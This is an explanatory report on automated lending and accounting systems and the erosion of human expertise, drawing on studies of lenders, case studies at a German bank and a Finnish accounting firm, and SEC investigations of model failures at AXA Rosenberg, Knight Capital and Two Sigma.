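Lenders that still had underwriters could have sent them more applications once the automated systems looked unreliable, but Khoei estimates that these lenders moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human review. Before the pandemic, underwriters decided about 24% of loans at these lenders, so the shift would have increased their work by about a tenth. Reviewing every application would have quadrupled it.

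Khoei's explanation is that the underwriters were already busy and lenders couldn't quickly hire more. New underwriters need time to develop judgement, and even experienced ones have to learn a lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Fully automated lenders had nobody to pass the applications to. This supports the concern that human judgement is a weak fallback once a lender has cut its underwriting staff.

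The loan data don't show staffing, however, and managers may not have seen a need for more human review. At Nissan and Volkswagen, Khoei's averages imply that the automated share near the thresholds rose from about 28% before the pandemic to about 41% afterwards, possibly because inflated credit scores put more applicants above the thresholds. If so, the lenders' rules sent more people to the automated system just when applicants' scores had become less reliable.

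### Online lenders that stopped lending

Some lenders responded to the same shock by withdrawing. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied an online platform through which small businesses apply to many lenders. In March 2020, demand for loans was twice its pre-pandemic level, but supply collapsed as most of the lenders sharply cut their lending or stopped altogether over the month.

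Traditional lenders often combine hard and soft information, but Ben-David and colleagues describe these online lenders as relying only on hard data fed into statistical models. A lender could learn little from a café's January bank statements about whether it would survive being closed in April. Ben-David and colleagues think the lenders probably withdrew because their models were more likely to be miscalibrated. According to Khoei, the researchers also found that the terms of the remaining loans were essentially unchanged.

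The lenders seem to have recognised the danger within weeks, and nobody needed to understand how a model worked to see that conditions had changed. They protected themselves when they stopped making loans, but this left businesses unable to borrow when they most needed to. A lender with experienced loan officers might have been able to identify the businesses that were still worth lending to.

A lender might instead have stopped lending because it ran out of money. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-David and colleagues put more weight on the lenders' finances. A shock that reduces the value of a lender's existing loans can leave it short of funds for new ones, and the supply of credit shrank regardless of how creditworthy the applicants were. Such a lender would have to stop even if it had excellent underwriters. It is well documented that lending collapsed, but not how much of the collapse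 was due to the models.

### When lenders stopped collecting soft information

In both pandemic studies, the shock came from outside the lenders, but lenders can also cause a distribution shift by changing what their staff do. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines this in American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation.

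The mechanism has several steps:

1. A lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default, so its staff have good reason to look beyond the application form. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives examples of what they might ask, such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether any large expenses are coming up.
2. A lender that sells its loans is paid according to what investors can see, mainly hard information such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.
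3. Finding out about the borrower's job now costs the lender time without raising the price of the loan, so staff stop asking. They also have less reason to refuse someone whose numbers look good but whose circumstances don't.
4. Among borrowers with the same numbers, those who get loans are therefore riskier than before.
5. A model trained on the older loans can't detect this, because the numbers haven't changed. It predicts too few defaults.

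An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and want identical loans. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default. The other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 30% chance. A careful loan officer identifies and refuses 15 of those 20, which leaves 85 borrowers and an expected 5.5 defaults:

80 × 5% + 5 × 30% = 5.5, or 6.5% of 85 loans

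A model trained on these loans learns that people with this score default 6.5% of the time. If the lender then stops asking about jobs and approves everyone, the expected number of defaults is:

80 × 5% + 20 × 30% = 10, or 10% of 100 loans

The model still predicts 6.5%, and monitoring the applications would raise no alarm, because they haven't changed.

The mortgage records fit this account. As securitisation grew, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on hard information. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made when securitisation was low and applied it to loans made when it was high. The model predicted too few defaults, particularly for borrowers who had provided few documents, had low credit scores or were borrowing a large share of the home's value. A conversation with a loan officer should reveal the most about these borrowers.

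Falling house prices also raised defaults in the subprime crisis, and they would have especially affected people whose loans were large relative to the value of their homes. But they don't as easily explain why interest rates had come to depend more on hard information while lenders were still making the loans.

The lenders in this study lost the incentive to use a skill, not necessarily the skill itself. But the same thing could happen to a bank that replaces its loan officers with a model. The bank trains the model on loans the officers approved, so the model's estimates are right for people who passed an officer's checks. Once the officers leave, nobody does those checks, and the model may be wrong from its first day. To notice the problem, somebody would have to know what the officers used to do and that the training data depended on it. Understanding how the model turns inputs into a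 score wouldn't reveal this.

### A Chinese lender that brought officers back

The small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied was founded in Zhejiang province in late 2015. Until 2020, its loan officers made the decisions, using financial data and what they learned about a business's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model decided every application without human involvement. Since then, the model has made recommendations and loan officers have made the final decisions.

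Chen and colleagues say the company brought back human judgement because conditions had changed. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risk with higher rates. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more. They don't cite a failure of the model, which still worked as designed but had become less suited to the market.

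The company hired experienced people from other financial institutions rather than bringing back its earlier officers. It could regain some of the credit expertise it had dropped a few years before because other lenders had kept employing loan officers. This gives some support to the view that a firm needn't maintain skills it seldom uses. But if every lender in a market automated at about the same time, there would soon be few experienced officers to hire.

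Under the new arrangement, the model uses more than 20,000 pieces of data to recommend whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns the case at random to an officer, who typically spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers approved credit limits averaging 162,000 yuan at an interest rate of 14.5%, compared with the model's recommendation of 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. The model had recommended refusing 61% of these borrowers.

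Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned more than the model's recommendations would have, by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent. But the results varied widely between loans, and the officers reduced profit on about 43% of them. The table compares the officers' contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent, on loans with and without certain features.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
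|---|---|
| Officer noted that relatives would support the borrower | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Borrower already had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind the usual number of approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −0.48 |
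| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |

Officers added profit when they found information the model lacked, but reduced it when they had a reason to be lenient, were probably tired, or reassessed hard information the model had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret this reassessment as distrust of the algorithm. One officer told them that with over ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model".

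In July 2024 the company began judging officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and ties to a borrower's home province did less harm. But officers also lost more when they second-guessed the model on hard information, perhaps because they felt more responsible for the result.

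The profit figures should be read with caution because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had followed the model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an officer approves a limit of 200,000 yuan, while the model recommends 100,000 at a higher rate. The borrower takes 100,000 yuan, and the researchers assume the borrower would have taken 50,000 under the model's limit. The officer's loan makes a profit of 5,933 yuan, or 5.9% of the amount lent, while the model's would have made 3,491 yuan, or 7.0%. The officer's loan makes more profit because it is larger, which is a real gain only if the company had no equally good use for the other 50,000 yuan.

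When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that borrowers would take the same amount unless the model's limit prevented it, the results became much weaker, and only two of their five measures of soft information still made a clear difference. They also assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the model's terms. The company almost always recovered at least the money it had lent, so the records can't show whether officers prevented serious losses.

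The arrangement may have another benefit not included in these figures. The company gets repayment records for thousands of people its model would have turned away, though they aren't a random sample because officers chose whom to approve.

### Better use of the same numbers

The records of another Chinese small-business lender also show officers having trouble with hard information. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans made between 2011 and 2015, when the lender had no scoring model. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, and the main decision was how much to lend. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, and Liu could see all the recorded information the officers saw.

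Liu trained a boosted-tree model on some of the loans and tested it on the rest. In the test, Liu kept the loan sizes that officers had approved each month but gave the largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest. The officers' decisions had earned a profit of 15.6% of the amount lent. Liu estimates that the model's allocation would have earned 21.5%, or 38% more.

The model used 147 of the 205 recorded inputs, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news. If one of a borrower's accounting figures was among the worst 5%, officers were 28% more likely to rank the borrower differently from the model, and they tended to lend too little. More experienced officers overreacted no less, and possibly more, which counts somewhat against the view that long practice makes people good at judging loan files.

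An ordinary linear regression earned only 13.5%, less than the officers. But Liu reports similar results to the boosted trees with several other methods, including LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak inputs and that people can usually read. A lender might therefore have captured much of the gain with a carefully built simple model instead of an opaque one.

The officers did contribute soft information. Liu measured it as the part of each loan's size that the recorded facts couldn't explain, and found that it predicted repayment. The same striking figures that led officers to misjudge the numbers also prompted them to find out more, for instance by phoning the borrower about a sudden fall in cash flow. Liu got the best results, better than those of the officers or the ordinary model, by training a model only on loans from the officers most skilled at gathering soft information.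 But a lender could keep such a model up to date only while it still had skilled officers.

Liu's test simulated lending to borrowers whom loan officers had already approved. The model divided money among them better than the officers did, but the test doesn't show what would happen if officers stopped screening applicants, which is the change that caused trouble in the mortgage records. The data also didn't include a shock like the pandemic. In a version of the test that used only past data, the model overtook the officers in its sixth month, so a lender might need about half a year of new repayment records before a model was useful again in a changed economy.

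### Copying the managers' judgement

A bank might not need to keep its experts if a model could reproduce their judgement. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, tried this with 37,449 risk ratings of business customers at a large US bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1 to 15. A manager then reviewed the rating and could change it, using information such as how well the company's leaders had handled past difficulties.

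Managers kept the scorecard's rating about 55% of the time, and when they changed it, they more often rated the customer as riskier. Yet a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the manager's final rating exactly in 95.9% of cases. Without the qualitative information, such as assessments of a company's management, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Most of what looked like intuition seems to have followed patterns in the financial data. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a fairly simple algorithm could do this part of the managers' job.

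The 95.9% may overstate the model's performance. The ratings cover only 4,414 customers, with more than eight ratings each on average, and Harding and Vasconcelos don't report keeping each customer's ratings together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The model may therefore have predicted some ratings by recognising companies from its training data. A fairer test would use only companies that were not in that data.

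The study measures how closely the model agreed with the managers, not whether the managers were right. A model that copies them also copies their mistakes, and it has no examples of how they would react to events that haven't happened yet. If managers in 2020 lowered the ratings of restaurants before any had missed a payment, a model trained on data up to 2018 could not have learned to do the same.

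The managers also became easier to predict. Harding and Vasconcelos trained a separate model for each year, and accuracy rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. They suggest that the scorecard may have improved or that managers may have come to rely on it more, but they can't tell which from their data. The difference matters to a bank that uses the manager's review as a check on the scorecard. Managers would have had less to correct if the scorecard had improved, but if they were deferring to it, the bank was gradually losing its second opinion while still paying for it. The bank could not easily have detected that loss from defaults, because it recorded only 359 in nine years.

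## Case studies of workplaces after decisions were automated

Harding and Vasconcelos could not tell from the bank's records whether its managers had come to defer to the scorecard. To learn how people behave once a system makes the decisions, researchers have to ask them. Two teams have done this in depth, one at a German bank and one at a Finnish accounting firm.

### A bank whose loan consultants no longer decide

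Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied Main Finance, a pseudonym for a German banking group with more than 9,000 branches. In 2019 they interviewed 39 of its loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplies its lending system, CleverLoan (also a pseudonym).

The supplier's earlier tool only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. Since 2017, CleverLoan has decided applications for loans of up to $100,000 by itself, most of them unsecured loans for cars, holidays or home improvements. It also sets the terms, and it changes its criteria as it learns from repayments. A consultant enters the customer's details, waits a few minutes and passes on the decision, which consultants can't override.

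Strich and colleagues describe four problems at the bank, drawing on their earlier article, *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020). Online rivals approved loans in days, while Main Finance took weeks. It had too many front-desk staff and too few qualified loan consultants. Defaults were high, which the bank blamed on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements, and profits were falling. The bank was therefore short of credit expertise before it automated, and it introduced CleverLoan partly in response to that shortage.

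Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with Tim, a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate a house. Under the old process, a consultant who had known Tim for years would have approved the loan despite occasional overdrafts and a debt to another bank, and the money would have arrived nearly four weeks after the first meeting. CleverLoan refuses the loan within minutes because Tim owes too much. The example doesn't show that the consultant was right, because the consultant's knowledge of Tim could be valuable soft information, or their relationship could be the kind of personal tie that made loan officers too lenient at the Chinese small-business lender.

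Strich and colleagues report that the bank now decides faster, has fewer defaults and makes more profit on small loans, and that it has moved front-desk staff into lending. They give no figures for defaults or profits, but the bank was pleased enough to plan similar systems for commercial loans, construction finance and securities.

The lending rules at Main Finance were opaque because their supplier kept them secret. European law required the logic to be comprehensible, and the supplier's chief executive described it as a scorecard that management validates. But only a few of the supplier's managers and employees knew the logic. The supplier didn't share it with the consultants or managers at Main Finance, even though the bank was lending its own money.

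### Experienced consultants and newcomers

Consultants who had made loan decisions before CleverLoan mostly resented it. They had needed special training and long experience to get the job, and some had compared their standing in town to a mayor's or a pastor's. "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant," one said. Most felt that the system had deskilled them.

The consultants described a job that no longer needed their skill, which doesn't mean they had lost it. Nobody tested whether they had become worse at judging loan files, and some were sure they hadn't. One said they could still look after customers if the system went offline, while the newer consultants would be helpless. At the time of the interviews, CleverLoan had been deciding loans for only about two years. Main Finance was still in the phase Bainbridge described, in which former operators supervise the machine and still remember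 how to do the work.

The newer consultants had come from the front desk or from outside the bank, and needed only a short training course. They liked the system, and one said that because it made the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes". When a customer objected to a refusal, they could show the customer the screen and end the discussion. CleverLoan also produced a guide for the conversation, which they followed closely, although one admitted that they sometimes could not explain a refusal convincingly.

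They could also ask the supplier questions by live chat without leaving the customer. Before the bank had this feature, many had been afraid that asking for help would make them look incompetent. The chat solved that problem, but they also no longer had to consult experienced colleagues, who might have taught them how to judge a borrower.

Strich and colleagues warn that newer staff might miss errors in the system because they don't know enough to question it. The prediction is reasonable, but they don't report any such error. They also found that experienced consultants had taken up new work. CleverLoan notifies the bank when a customer applies for credit elsewhere, and some consultants use this to invite the customer in and offer to combine their debts into one loan. Others spent the time they saved selling pensions and savings plans.

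Main Finance had not meant to dismiss or demote its consultants. Strich and colleagues point out that German labour law often prevents employers from doing so when technology takes over a task. In a country with weaker protection, a bank might have lost its experienced consultants within months and been unable to use them as a fallback.

### Overrides disguised as data

After many refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, CleverLoan's repayment records indicated that recent arrivals were more likely to default. The system then began refusing anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve the rule, but Strich and colleagues don't say whether anyone at Main Finance was consulted.

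The rule may well have reduced defaults, but it treats a newly arrived engineer with a permanent contract the same as someone with no job. A loan consultant could easily tell the two apart. The rule also stops the bank from lending to newcomers, so the bank gets no new repayment records to check whether the rule is still justified.

Some experienced consultants worked out that length of residence mattered and began changing the entry, which CleverLoan didn't check against other sources. One consultant described changing one year to two, which could turn a refusal into an approval. The same consultant believed the minimum was a year, not six months, so staff were evidently guessing at the rule from the decisions they saw. The consultants changed entries partly to help customers they liked and partly, Strich and colleagues think, to regain some of their old influence.

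The supplier used software to look for entries that a consultant had changed after a refusal, though some of these changes were honest corrections of typing errors. The supplier usually ignored a single consultant but stepped in when it found a cluster at one branch. The bank bore any losses.

After the bank removed the official override, some staff created an unofficial one by entering false information about customers. In one way this was worse than an ordinary override, because the false information went into the system's training data. Suppose a customer who has lived in Germany for four months gets a loan because the file lists two years. If the customer repays, the repayment adds nothing to the system's data on newcomers. If the customer defaults, the data make long-term residents look slightly riskier than they are. Strich and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so its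 effect on the model could have been negligible.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

Main Finance kept its system, so its staff never had to show what they could do without it, but staff at AccComp, an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, had to work without theirs. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews about the case with 16 people, including two from the software's supplier and one from a national accounting association. AccComp's work was not lending, and its software followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. But *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern that machine-learning predictions may hinder employees from developing skills they would need if the firm withdrew the system.

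The software, FAMSyst, handled fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. These lose value over time, and companies often write off that loss at different rates in their accounts and for tax. For example, a company that buys a machine for €100,000 might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts but deduct 25% of the remaining value each year for tax.

| | Written off in the accounts | Deducted for tax | Total difference so far |
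|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| Year 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €23,750 |

Someone has to record the difference every year. Otherwise the error grows and becomes hard to trace, and a large client may have hundreds of such assets. The tax authority gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

AccComp introduced FAMSyst in 2008. Accountants entered the price of each asset and the method for writing it off, and the software calculated the rest and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. In 2015, after seven years, managers replaced it to simplify the firm's computer systems. (An earlier paper by the same team reports more than a decade of use.) The new package had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

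*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes accountants who struggled after their firm replaced an automated system, and who at first didn't know what was missing. They had asked for certain features in the new system but couldn't name everything the old one had done. The firm left out one function as a "luxury feature", but it turned out to be the one that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax return.

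Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. According to the 2018 paper, nobody had recorded the differences for two years. AccComp had to pay consultants from FAMSyst's supplier to trace them, and one accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The accountant who knew FAMSyst best had left soon after managers decided to drop it.

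### How the skill faded unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain these events with a feedback model, a diagram of causes that circle back on themselves. They start from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep more or drink coffee. Coffee works sooner, but someone who relies on it has less reason to fix their sleep, and so needs more coffee. Accountants with a difficult task can likewise practise until it becomes easy, or hand it to software. The model then runs as follows:

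1. **Reliance.** The software does the task quickly and well, so the accountants leave more of it to the software.
2. **Complacency.** Nothing goes wrong, and they stop expecting that anything will. The tax office used to query their reports regularly but now rarely did.
3. **Less attention to the activity.** They no longer follow how the software reaches its figures.
4. **Less attention to competence.** They stop keeping up with tax law. One accountant recalled tuning out during training, since the software would take account of any new rule anyway.
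5. **Less attention to outputs.** They send off reports without checking them. When the tax office did ask a question, one accountant simply pasted in the answer that FAMSyst suggested.
6. **Hidden skill erosion.** They forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed. Doing the task by hand would now be harder than before, which makes the software more attractive and leads back to the first step.

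Managers' decisions created a second feedback loop. Because the software saved time and caused no visible problems, they saw no reason to insist on training. One accountant went to outside courses and passed on what they had learned. The firm encouraged the others to go but didn't require it, and it never tested their skills. As a result, that accountant held most of the remaining knowledge, which the firm lost when they left.

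FAMSyst was less opaque than boosted trees. It had a function that showed the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the function may even have encouraged reliance, because staff knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one. Many participants in Chan's experiment also declined to see an explanation that was one click away. A bank that buys an explanation tool or switches to an interpretable model could still lose its credit expertise in this way.

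The researchers chose the model after learning what happened at AccComp, so the case is not an independent test of it. They asked other professional accountants to review the model, and the accountants found it relevant to their work. This makes the model plausible but doesn't show that each arrow in its diagram represents a real cause. The model has no numbers, so it can't predict how many years of reliance are safe. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced skill loss first-hand.

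One of the accountants interviewed for the 2018 paper had never done this work without the software and so had no manual skill to lose. The same is true of the newer consultants at Main Finance. Whether staff have forgotten a skill or never had it makes little difference to a firm that suddenly needs them to take over, but it affects how much training they need. Someone who has forgotten the skill may need only a refresher, while someone who never had it has to learn from the beginning.

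One could also read the case as an argument for keeping good software. The researchers report no errors by FAMSyst, and the trouble began only when the firm removed it. The 2018 paper questions the value of keeping manual skills if accounting is becoming more automated. AccComp's accounting manager also said that profit margins were too thin for so much manual work.

Two facts weaken this reading. The accountants were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check, so an error in FAMSyst would probably have reached the tax office. Managers also removed the software without realising how much it did, partly because its daily users couldn't tell them. A lender that no longer understands its scoring system could make the same mistake when it changes supplier, for example to cut costs or because the supplier has failed. It would also be in a weak position to negotiate with its current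 supplier.

### Getting the skill back

AccComp's accountants did recover their skills. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they compared its past results with their own calculations and used its spreadsheets to work out its methods. They read the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers organised workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the software's removal, they were clearly improving.

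The accountants had written rules and old records with correct answers to practise on, which loan officers would lack. Their mistakes also showed up fairly soon, because balance sheets have to match and the tax office queries the figures. Underwriters could practise on old files, but nobody outside the bank recalculates its lending decisions, and mistakes in new loans take longer to appear. Lenders may find it quicker to hire people, as the Chinese lender did when it brought back human decisions.

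AccComp continued to pursue automation, and later tried to add functions to the new package for the repetitive parts of the work. At the same time, it changed how its teams shared knowledge. Team leaders were to help only when members couldn't solve a problem among themselves, so that knowledge would no longer be limited to one person.

### Several people in the loop

Main Finance took decisions away from all its branch staff, but German lenders vary in whether they do this. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others worked for organisations such as debt-advice services, the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator. The interviewees said the lenders' systems followed rules set by management and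 did not use machine learning.

These systems rate each loan application green, red or yellow. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should refuse it. Yellow means that the system can't decide, so a risk analyst reviews the application largely independently. Züger and colleagues found that many people shape the result, whereas policy on the human in the loop often assumes that one person checks each decision.

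| Person | Part in the decision |
|---|---|
| Managers | Set the rules that the system applies |
| IT staff | Build those rules into the system |
| Front-desk advisers | Help customers enter their details correctly and spot unusual cases |
| Risk analysts | Decide when the system is unsure |
| Applicants | Enter their own details when they apply online |

Advisers seem most useful in unusual cases. In one example, a man had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment was enough to live on until then, but the system recorded that he had no income. An adviser who talks to the customer can see what is wrong and ask for a manual decision. Someone applying online has no adviser to notice the problem, and the form may have no space to explain it.

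The arrangement also keeps the analysts in practice, which Main Finance's didn't do for its consultants. But they mainly see cases that the system can't clearly classify. If a fault leaves more cases unclear, they will receive more files and may notice a pattern, but if it produces a wrong green or red light, the file may never reach them. It isn't clear whether front-desk staff can stop such a decision. *Crediting Humans* describes staff overruling the system, while the research institute HIIG's own summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), says that front-desk staff have no authority in clear cases. Practice probably differs between banks.

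Many of these people didn't understand the system they worked with. Some who used it constantly called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of rules. HIIG reports that no person or institution had an overview of the whole process. These lenders had both credit and model expertise, but often in different people. The adviser to the man with the severance payment knew that he could repay, and the managers knew how the system defined income, but correcting the rule for everyone in his situation would require both pieces of knowledge. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the entire process and keep the others informed.

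The study describes what people do but doesn't measure how well they do it. Most interviewees valued experience highly, but they were often talking about their own profession, and nobody compared their decisions with repayment records. Remembering past cases can make a loan officer's decisions worse as well as better. One adviser complained of colleagues who turned down a customer because another business in the same industry had once defaulted.

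### Measuring the loss

Interviews in a single firm can establish that something is possible and how it came about. Those at AccComp showed that qualified professionals can forget part of their own job without noticing. Interviews can also reveal behaviour that firms don't record, such as the false entries at Main Finance. They can't show how common either problem is. The researchers discovered the skill erosion at AccComp by accident, while studying automation more generally, and few firms would invite outsiders to examine such a loss, so the small number of published cases is a poor guide to how many exist. People's memories of their past abilities are also an unreliable measure of skill.

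The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier measured how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in examinations without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

Critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate. In a hypothetical example, if doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 16% of low-risk ones, and half the patients are high-risk, the overall rate is 28%. If the high-risk share fell to a quarter, the rate would drop to 22% with no loss of skill. That would be a big change in the patient mix, but a smaller one could still account for part of the decline. Critics also pointed out that the study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they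 spent on each examination. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

*Brainrot* (2026) states more confidently that AI harmed the doctors' performance, and describes the examinations as randomly assigned to take place with or without AI. Random assignment makes those two groups comparable, but the finding about skill depends on comparing patients who came before the AI with those who came after it, which random assignment doesn't address.

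*Brainrot* also reports on people learning to program. Those with access to generative AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they used the AI passively. They weren't significantly more efficient either. Programmers need to be able to read code and find errors to check an AI's work. Main Finance's newer consultants are learning to lend in a similarly passive way, since CleverLoan gives them the answer before they try to judge the borrower themselves.

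## Investigated failures: how faults were found and repaired

AccComp learned of its missing records when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. For some larger failures, official investigations and lawsuits describe how the fault got in, how long it lasted, who noticed, how they found the cause, and how the firm repaired the system and compensated people.

The four cases here involve three investment and trading firms and a company that bought houses. All four led to proceedings under US securities law, which deals with missing controls and misleading statements, so those who wrote the case documents had little reason to discuss whether staff had lost their skills.

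### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that picked shares largely without human involvement. One part rated companies, another estimated risk, and a third, the optimizer, balanced the ratings against the risk and recommended a portfolio. Some of the risk was specific to one company, and the rest, called common factor risk, came from things that move many shares at once, such as trouble in an industry or a country.

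The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, describes the fault in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code linking it to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model sent their figures as percentages and others as decimals, but the optimizer didn't convert them to the same scale.

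An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a portfolio has a specific risk of 20% and a common factor risk of 15%. If the two are unrelated, the total is:

√(20² + 15²) = 25%

If the common factor risk arrives as 0.15 instead of 15, the optimizer calculates:

√(20² + 0.15²) ≈ 20.0%

The common factor risk has practically disappeared, so the optimizer sees almost no danger in putting far too much money into one industry.

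Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations before the launch didn't reveal the error. Clients complained that their portfolios were performing badly and were too heavily invested in certain industries, and by early 2009 a team in London was testing the model in response. In June 2009, 26 months after the error began, an employee at the group's research company compared a new version of the risk model with the old one, saw unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion.

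The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet and wait, according to the SEC (2011). The firm corrected its US portfolios in September and the others by early November. Its chief executive learned of the error in late November, and its clients were told in April 2010. Until then, the firm had blamed the poor results on volatile markets, among other things.

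To work out compensation, consultants estimated how much extra exposure to each common factor the error gave each portfolio every month, and what that exposure cost. For example, if a $100 million portfolio held an extra 5% in bank shares during a month when banks did 4 percentage points worse than the shares it would otherwise have held, the error cost it $200,000. They also allowed for what the lost money would have earned later. The total came to $216.8 million across 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios, and AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay it and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

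The SEC doesn't mention machine learning. The error got in because checks were weak, and it lasted longer because it was concealed. Secrecy also made the model opaque, because only a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. One expert on the model found the error, and another, who the SEC found had programmed the model, hid it. Clients who had never seen the code could tell from their holdings that something was wrong, but not what had caused it.

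### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes, a fault there cost twice as much as AXA Rosenberg's. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers.
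2. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. Without the count, Power Peg wouldn't know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August, customers' orders flipped the switch. Seven servers ran the new code, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

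The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in the market. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

An internal system gave Knight's staff some warning by sending a group of them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

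Their attempted repair made things worse. The trouble had begun just after they installed the new code, so they reasonably guessed that the code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. New orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. It also criticised Knight for having no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. According to the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, but its orders also moved prices for other traders, some of whom gained money while others lost it.

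Knight's failure involved ordinary order-routing software, and weak controls were the main cause. Missing expertise may have contributed, because somebody who remembered Power Peg might have understood the emails. But an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have contained the damage even if nobody understood the fault.

### Altered models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses models' forecasts to trade. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, an employee who built such models, secretly changed at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly made the models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models and presented the results as original.

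A firm that combines forecasts expects their errors to partly cancel out, but they don't if one forecast is a hidden copy of another. If two unrelated forecasts are each typically off by 4 percentage points, their average is typically off by 4/√2, or about 2.8 points. If one is a copy of the other, the average is still typically off by 4 points, but the firm treats it as more reliable and may buy too much. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

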